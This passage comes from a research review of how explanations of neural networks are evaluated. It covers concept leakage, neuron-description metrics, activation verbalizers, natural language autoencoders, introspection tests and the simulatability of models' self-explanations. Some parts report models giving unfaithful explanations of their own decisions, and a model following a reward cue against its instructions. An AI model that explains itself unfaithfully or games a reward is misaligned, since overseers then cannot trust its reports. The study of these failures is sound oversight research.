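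To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most related to the label. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of the least related concepts and another on the predicted values, then added more concepts step by step. If the predicted values identify the label better than the true values, they must contain extra information about the label. The leakage score averages this advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Each table cell gives concept AUC, then leakage.

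| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | People | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.75, 0.41 | 0.91, 0.10 |
| Naïve | LLaVA's yes-or-no answers | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.51, 0.99 | 0.43, 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP's image-text similarity | 0.31, 0.81 | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP's image-text similarity | 0.31, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO's detections | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.02 |

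Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage in these results. On CelebA, the ordinary model and LaBo leaked about equally, although one had twice the concept AUC of the other. On CUB, the model with the most accurate concepts leaked most.

Many of the AUCs are far below 0.5, the value for random guessing. Poor training labels alone would not normally cause this, so the exact figures are somewhat suspect. Concept AUC was also a better guide to other kinds of quality, as models with a higher AUC tended to have concepts less mixed up with one another.

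### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The low leakage on CUB may be partly due to how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even in photographs that don't show them. The resulting concept labels are enough to identify the species, so predicted concepts can contain little more information about the species than the "true" ones do. The knee X-rays each kept their own labels.

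In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the majority labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two sets of labels agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Someone who described every photograph exactly as its annotator did would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%, while the concept bottleneck model they tested had 94.8%. A model that recognises the species by any means could score 100% by looking up the majority labels for that species. So on CUB, concept accuracy is a flawed measure even of how well the concepts describe the photograph, because it rewards describing a typical member of the species.

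The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the species from the original annotations alone. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the concept bottleneck model. The 37.5% figure is a rough benchmark, not an upper limit, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels omit shades of colour that a network may detect.

Much of the extra accuracy seems to come from other parts of the image. When each concept score could depend on the whole image, the scores alone were enough to identify 72% of the birds. Restricting each score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels lowered this to 43%, and a patch of 9 by 9 pixels lowered it to 16%. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so the patches may not explain the whole drop.

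Even with small patches, the model often used the wrong part of the bird. The patch with the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, mostly because the model used the head to predict both. Training on the original annotations changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers but displays a single score for it. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the displayed score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Users would have learned little from the concept scores about why the prediction changed.

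### What interventions miss

An intervention changes a concept's predicted value inside the model, not the photograph. It can show that the label predictor uses the value called "curved beak", but not that the concept predictor got that value from the beak. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the input to add or remove the concept, which is closer to a test of counterfactual faithfulness.

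Good results under intervention don't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models with more leakage sometimes respond better to interventions. Developers often train these models by randomly replacing predicted concept values with true ones, and the embeddings the model uses after such a correction can come to hold extra information about the label.

Most published results also come from simulations that take the corrections from stored annotations. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such interventions raised accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 83.16%. They fixed 60.67% of the original errors but turned 9.92% of the correct labels into wrong ones. Real users have to spot the mistakes themselves. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues asked people to identify fraudulent emails.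 Participants who saw the concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. Those who saw only the model's label were right 81% of the time, and the difference was not significant.

### The case for leakage

Removing leakage can make labels less accurate. In the example with three species, rounding the concept values would stop the leak but cut label accuracy to 67%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so useful models need some leakage. Leakage is "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the concepts omit, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises a model during training for labels that are wrong even when all its concepts have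 their true values.

The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A leaky model, which passed these concepts and 500 unnamed numbers to its label predictor, identified 73.3% of the birds. A comparison model without the extra numbers identified 47.6%. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, 0.937 and 0.939, and the leaky model did better under interventions. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights in common, compared with 4.45 for two comparison models trained from different random starting points.

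These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. They also support treating the named concepts as a partial explanation, because the concepts affect the label in much the same way in both models. But they don't support the claim that the concepts explain the whole decision. The leaky model has an advantage of nearly 26 percentage points, but it also uses 500 unnamed numbers, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The nearly equal concept AUCs don't rule this out, because concept AUC is calculated without those numbers.

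Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions. This reply confuses identifying the bird with explaining the model's prediction. If a label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts may not be enough to identify the bird, but anyone who knows the weights can work out why the model gave its label, even when the label is wrong. A leaky model gives up some of this explainability for accuracy. That may suit a birdwatcher who just wants the right species, but it is worse for a doctor who needs to know what a recommendation was based on.

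The paper also says that most claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable, because they don't define interpretability. Faithfulness is specific enough to test. Saralajew and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the concept scores that their concept embedding model displays, and it identified 69.7% of the birds. The model itself identified 76.9%, so it used some information that the displayed scores left out.

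## Scoring descriptions of neurons, features and activations

The developers of a concept bottleneck model decide what its internal values should mean before they train it. Most networks are trained without assigned meanings, so interpretability researchers try to work out after training what the parts of a network respond to.

The smallest such part is a neuron, which takes in numbers from other neurons and produces one number, called its activation. A high activation means the neuron responds strongly to the current input. "Activations" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for one word or image. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of features, drawn from a much longer list, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations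 from that mixture. Only a few features are active at once, and each usually responds to something narrower than a neuron does.

Some autoencoders have millions of features, so researchers use language models to describe the features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical system. The system runs 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and records where each feature is active. A language model then reads 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description such as "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

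Another language model is used to score the description. In simulation scoring, the model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In detection, the model judges which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

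These scores compare a description with the model's activations. Let $a_k$ be the activations of part $k$ of the model on a set of inputs, and let $c_t$ record which of those inputs fit the description $t$. The score has the form $s(a_k, c_t)$. Replacing the model can change $a_k$ and therefore the score, so these scores pass the model-swap test.

But the formula has no term for the model's output. Suppose the hospital's tube-detecting classifier also had a neuron that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, but no later part of the network used it. "Edge of a collapsed lung" would perfectly describe that neuron but explain none of the classifier's decisions.

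### The pet neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that evaluations from 19 studies fit this formula, and ask which versions of it work. Their example is a neuron tested on six photographs, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the fraction of photographs activating the neuron that fit a description, and precision is the fraction of photographs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

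The description "animal" fits all six photographs, three of which activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3, its precision 3/6 and its IoU 3/6. The description "dog" fits two photographs, both of which activate the neuron, so its recall is 2/3, its precision 2/2 and its IoU 2/3.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
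| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right description is "pet", but "animal" has equally high recall, and "dog" and "cat" have equally high precision. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than the other three. Many studies show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. The missing-labels test starts with the set of inputs that fit a neuron's correct description and randomly removes half of them, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs to the original set until it doubles in size, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The researchers tried 18 metrics on real neurons from vision and language models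 and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests.

The five metrics that passed were IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test. Precision dropped for only 46% of real neurons in the missing-labels test.

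Plain accuracy failed both tests, mainly because most neurons are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and someone broadens a perfect description so that it also fits 10 wrong inputs. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the 9,980 inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron still count as correct. Concept accuracy has the same weakness.

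A poor choice of test inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute, so researchers often calculate it on a small sample, with half the inputs taken from the neuron's strongest activations and half chosen at random. Pearson correlation passed both tests on the full data, but with this sampling it dropped for only 60% of real neurons in the extra-labels test. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

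Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also took neurons with a known function, such as the output neuron for one class of image, and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88, and recall scored 0.67, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

### Trained and random networks

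A high score can also come from a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with ones trained on three random variants of each model. The first variant replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. The third was the model before training.

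They also ran a control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers calculated fuzzing scores as areas under the ROC curve. For the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the random variants overlapped from layer to layer. The control stayed near chance, so the fuzzing test was working.

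The random networks probably scored well because their features were simple. A random network still responds to the same token in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If token $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total, the entropy is

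$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. It tended to be lower in the random variants, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because it was also consistently high in the control, where the features had no recognisable meaning.

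The scores of trained and random networks don't overlap at every model size. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which description scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and their own random variants scored relatively low when the model was small. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which matters because researchers most want to understand large models.

Another reply is that random networks also compute something, and an autoencoder could be describing that computation faithfully. In toy experiments, a random network preserved the sparse structure of its input and may have strengthened it. This reply seems right. The scores measure whether a description is accurate, and a description such as "active on the word 'return'" can be accurate for a feature in a random network, so its accuracy is poor evidence that anyone has understood what a trained network learned.

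The model-swap test doesn't detect this problem, because a description of one feature in a trained network would usually score badly on an arbitrary feature of a random network. Heap and colleagues instead wrote new descriptions for each network and compared the average scores. They claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders succeeded on trained models, not that the autoencoders failed.

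### What a feature does to the output

One feature in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) responds mainly to sentences about business and finance. Strengthening it made the model favour words about war. The feature seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description based only on activating inputs would miss its effect on words about war.

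Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers fix the feature at a high value while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think". They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then reads the description and the three sets of text and has to pick the set that the described feature produced, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

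One study compared the usual descriptions, based on the inputs that activate a feature most, with descriptions based on the feature's effects. One effect-based method multiplies the feature's vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favours. Another strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. The usual descriptions did better on the input test and the effect-based ones generally did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests.

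The two kinds of description often differ in content as well. For 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the researchers compared the usual description with one based on the output matrix. The two were similar for 41 features, covered different aspects that made sense together for 23, and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 23, the output-based description was more general.

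Paulo and colleagues also scored some descriptions by intervening on the feature. Features with higher fuzzing scores for their input descriptions tended to have slightly lower scores for descriptions of their effects. This correlation is weak, but it is a reason not to treat fuzzing scores as a measure of how well anyone understands a feature's effects.

The output test has limits too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found it fairly noisy, and their methods can only describe effects that show up in the model's vocabulary. Forcing a feature to a high value shows what it can do, which may differ from what it did in a particular answer. In that answer, the feature might have been only weakly active, or other features might have outweighed it.

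### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also try to translate the activations from a single input into words, instead of describing one feature across many inputs. They copy the activations from the target model into another language model, the verbalizer, which answers a question about them or continues a sentence. Patchscopes does this with the activations for one token and usually needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) uses the activations for every token and trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations.

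Activations contain a lot of information about the input, so a verbalizer may report only what the target model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility. It defines "privileged" information as information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

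They used a standard test in which the verbalizer has to complete a fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The verbalizer was a copy of the target model. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
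|---|---|---|
| The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations for all tokens (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations for one token (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Reading the text worked at least as well as reading the activations. If the activations show that the input mentions the United States, the verbalizer can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. The verbalizers used the activations, since they had no other access to the input, but a correct answer on this test can't show that they extracted any information beyond what was in the input.

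The inversion experiment tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the target model's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question, without the activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama. With text reconstructed from the activations for all tokens, Llama's average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's. With activations for one token, its accuracy was about 0.3 using the better of the two reconstruction models, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes was marked correct if any of its many attempts contained the answer, and its average fell to about 0.1 when the researchers allowed only one attempt. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from it, though the experiment doesn't prove that verbalizers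 work this way.

In their most direct test, the researchers gave the target model and the verbalizer different knowledge. They trained the target on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's country and favourite food, and asked a verbalizer about them. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the target had learned. When the names and facts were both pure fantasy, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

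In the reverse case, where only the verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts, it gave them as answers about a target model that had never seen them. LIT's accuracy was between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes' between 24% and 50%, though a faithful translation should have contained none of these facts. Some of this accuracy may come from guessing, because the enlarged dataset used to train the verbalizer had at most ten possible answers for each attribute.

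The target model had learned the missing facts, but a simple classifier trained on its activations identified only 18% to 38% of them in the enlarged dataset. The verbalizers may therefore have failed partly because the activations didn't contain the answers. The experiments also used only models of about 8 billion parameters. Even so, the wrong answers are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a verbalizer to find out what another model knows.

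### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Newer methods have faced some harder tests. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalizers on more varied questions and tested them on models unlike those in training. One of these models plays Taboo, a game where it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer identified both the model's goal and the word, "tree".

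Taboo is a better test than naming a country's currency because the secret word never appears in the text. A good guesser could still work it out from the model's clues. But when Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used the game to test a related method in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions mentioned the word most often at the start of the model's reply, where there are few clues. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a secret that the text doesn't. Many other tests remain ambiguous. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may do well by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that.

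The related method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic in May. A verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. The researchers train both to make $\hat h$ close to $h$. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

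$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does depend on the target model, but it can be high for the wrong reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score can't establish that a description is true, because it compares vectors and not claims. Bazzani and Mossing note that a verbalizer could do well by repeating the original text word for word. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's early layers, so it could recalculate much of the activation from that text. The verbalizer also begins its training by learning to summarize the input text, which alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to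 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests of informativeness. Their stronger evidence comes from changing a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations. The model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time.

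That edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In another experiment, the model had to give an odd number while its instructions included a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, even though the edit didn't name the answer. These results are good evidence that the descriptions have some connection to how the model reaches its output. However, the autoencoders made false claims about the input at a substantial rate throughout training, so individual statements in a description may still be wrong.

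Several groups have tried to reduce these false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer to narrow down the range of activations that would fit its description instead of predicting a single one. This limits the growth of false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing reward claims that are true of the input text and penalise false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but the reward measures how accurately they describe the input. A judge can't check a claim about what the model was planning the way it can check whether a passage mentions a Korean king.

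Bazzani and Mossing also asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, using either the text itself or descriptions of Qwen's own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing each question, so verbalization can improve on the input-only baseline. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, which shows that the information was in the input. The descriptions revealed something that Qwen had detected but could not report when asked.

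In another test, they came closer to asking why a model made its decision. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then used the description to decide whether the mark had influenced Qwen. In an earlier version of this test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the marks indicated correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

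Scores on the new version rose early in training, but neither longer training nor the researchers' improved method raised them further. Scores on some other tests fell with longer training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. When an edit did change behaviour, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders had explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools do help investigators find out what a model has learned from narrow fine-tuning, so they may be better at revealing hidden knowledge or goals than at explaining ordinary decisions.

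### Can models read their own activations?

Some researchers have proposed that language models can report on their own internal states, which would reduce the need for a separate verbalizer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied input-only baselines to this claim as well.

In one experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. A model that succeeds seems to be aware of its own activations, but the groups may also differ in what the sentences are about. In one version, the groups largely separated sentences describing something unethical from the rest, so the model could have succeeded by judging the ethics.

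When Singh and colleagues defined the groups with random labels, so that the groups no longer matched any such property, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier with access only to the input did at least as well as the model. The random grouping may be an unfairly hard target, since a model could be aware of some of its states but not of an arbitrary combination of them. The input-only classifier is the more convincing control because it succeeds without access to the model's later layers.

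A different experiment avoids this objection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude sometimes said it did, and rarely said so when nothing had been injected. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer had to depend on the activations. But an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and the model might have been detecting only that.

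Singh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original experiment. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't change its activations. Both models frequently reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

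The researchers could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that language models lack introspection. They think training could probably teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart. But they argue that even then the model might only have learned to recognise signs of an injection, much as a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold.

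## Simulatability: whether an explanation helps predict the model

Few users can inspect a model's activations, but most can send it inputs and record its outputs. Simulatability tests require nothing more.

In forward simulation, the predictor, which may be a person or another model, receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. In both cases the basic score is

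$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}},$$

the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

Suppose someone sees one X-ray that the hospital's tube-detecting classifier flagged, and has to predict which of 100 others it will flag. The table shows what this person would predict from each of two explanations.

| X-rays | Number | Classifier's verdict | Prediction from "it detects tubes" | Prediction from "it detects collapsed lungs" |
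|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and collapse | 40 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Tube only | 20 | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Collapse only | 10 | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Neither | 30 | No flag | No flag | No flag |

Without an explanation, the person might predict a flag every time and be right in 60 cases. With the first explanation, the person gets all 100 right, a gain of 0.40. With the second, the person gets 70 right, a gain of 0.10. The second explanation is false, but it still helps because tubes and collapses usually appear together.

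### Undeserved gains

An explanation can also raise the score by revealing the model's answer. In forward simulation, "This portrait is fake because of the sixth finger" reveals that the verdict was "fake", whatever the detector's reasons were. Researchers call this leakage, though it is unrelated to the leakage in concept bottleneck models.

A subtler problem is that an accurate description of the input can help the predictor solve the task. If the decision model is usually right, a predictor who gets better at the task will also agree with the model more often. Suppose the detector is right with probability $a$ and the predictor with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. When there are only two possible answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$. If a description raises the predictor's accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$,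 the gain is

$$(2a - 1)(p_1 - p_0).$$

If a detector is right 95% of the time and a predictor improves from 70% to 90%, the gain is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, even though the description could come from someone who had never heard of the detector. The gain would be zero if the detector were right only half the time.

Forward simulation also fails the model-swap test. It compares the predictions with the model's labels, so another model with the same labels would get the same score for the same explanations. Counterfactual simulation can give the two models different scores because they may respond differently to the changed inputs.

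### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for leakage in forward simulation. They trained a language model, T5, to predict another model's outputs from the input, the explanation or both. They counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone.

For each example $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average $g_i$ separately over the $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking explanations, and then give the two averages equal weight:

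$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}} g_i\right).$$

If 90 leaking explanations have an average gain of 0.20 and 10 non-leaking ones have an average of −0.10, the ordinary gain is 0.17 but the leakage-adjusted score is 0.05.

Hase and colleagues did not treat leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer, as a fault in itself. Using T5, they estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

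On the sentence task, four systems had nearly the same BLEU scores, from 19.4 to 20.9, for overlap with human explanations. Their leakage-adjusted scores ranged from −15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the human explanations. Similarity to human explanations therefore did not indicate whether an explanation helped predict the model. Crowd workers' ratings were not much better as an indicator, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

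The adjustment has weaknesses. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cites the objection that frequent leakage can make the average unreliable. When 97% of explanations leak, half the score depends on the other 3%. T5 is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers acted as predictors for 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated with T5's at only 0.29. The adjusted score also still fails the model-swap test, because it uses only the original inputs and labels.

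### Asking about a different input

Testing an explanation on a changed input makes it harder for the explanation to give away the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. Anyone who believes this explanation should expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation described Morocco reasonably well, but it would have led a reader to predict the wrong answer about pork belly.

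Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions, and human annotators decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision is the share of these implied answers that the model actually gave. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a check, the researchers made each model defend answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

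People also rated the plausibility of the explanations. Among explanations for the same question, the rank correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.02. Agreement between raters was far higher, at 0.38, so noisy ratings can't account for the low correlation. This is some of the most direct evidence that a convincing explanation doesn't necessarily help people predict the model.

However, precision does not measure how much an explanation improves prediction, because the model's answers to some follow-up questions may have been easy to predict from its first answer alone.

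### Eighteen models explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, adds the missing baseline and divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

This normalized simulatability gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. In the X-ray example, it is 0.40/0.40 = 1 for the explanation about tubes and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for the one about collapsed lungs.

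The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets contain records of people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. For the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, the models had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

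Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. In the six datasets of records, the second question used another real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models acted as predictors. They received the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, with or without the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
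|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain was positive for all 18 models, and the table includes the models with the lowest and highest gains. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The average normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data and only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

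Individual explanations could be badly misleading. GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it.

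The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest gained about 5 percentage points, and the other three gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, all five tended to expect too much change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. So part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias, which a generic explanation might also do.

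### Explanations from other models

The researchers tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved.

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
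|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Help with solving the task can't explain much of the gain either. On the datasets with known answers, the models were right only about 58% of the time. At that accuracy, by the formula above, even a 20-point improvement at the task would produce a gain of only about 3 points. The gain more likely arises because language models share many assumptions about what predicts heart disease or a high income, so one model's reasons help predict another's answers.

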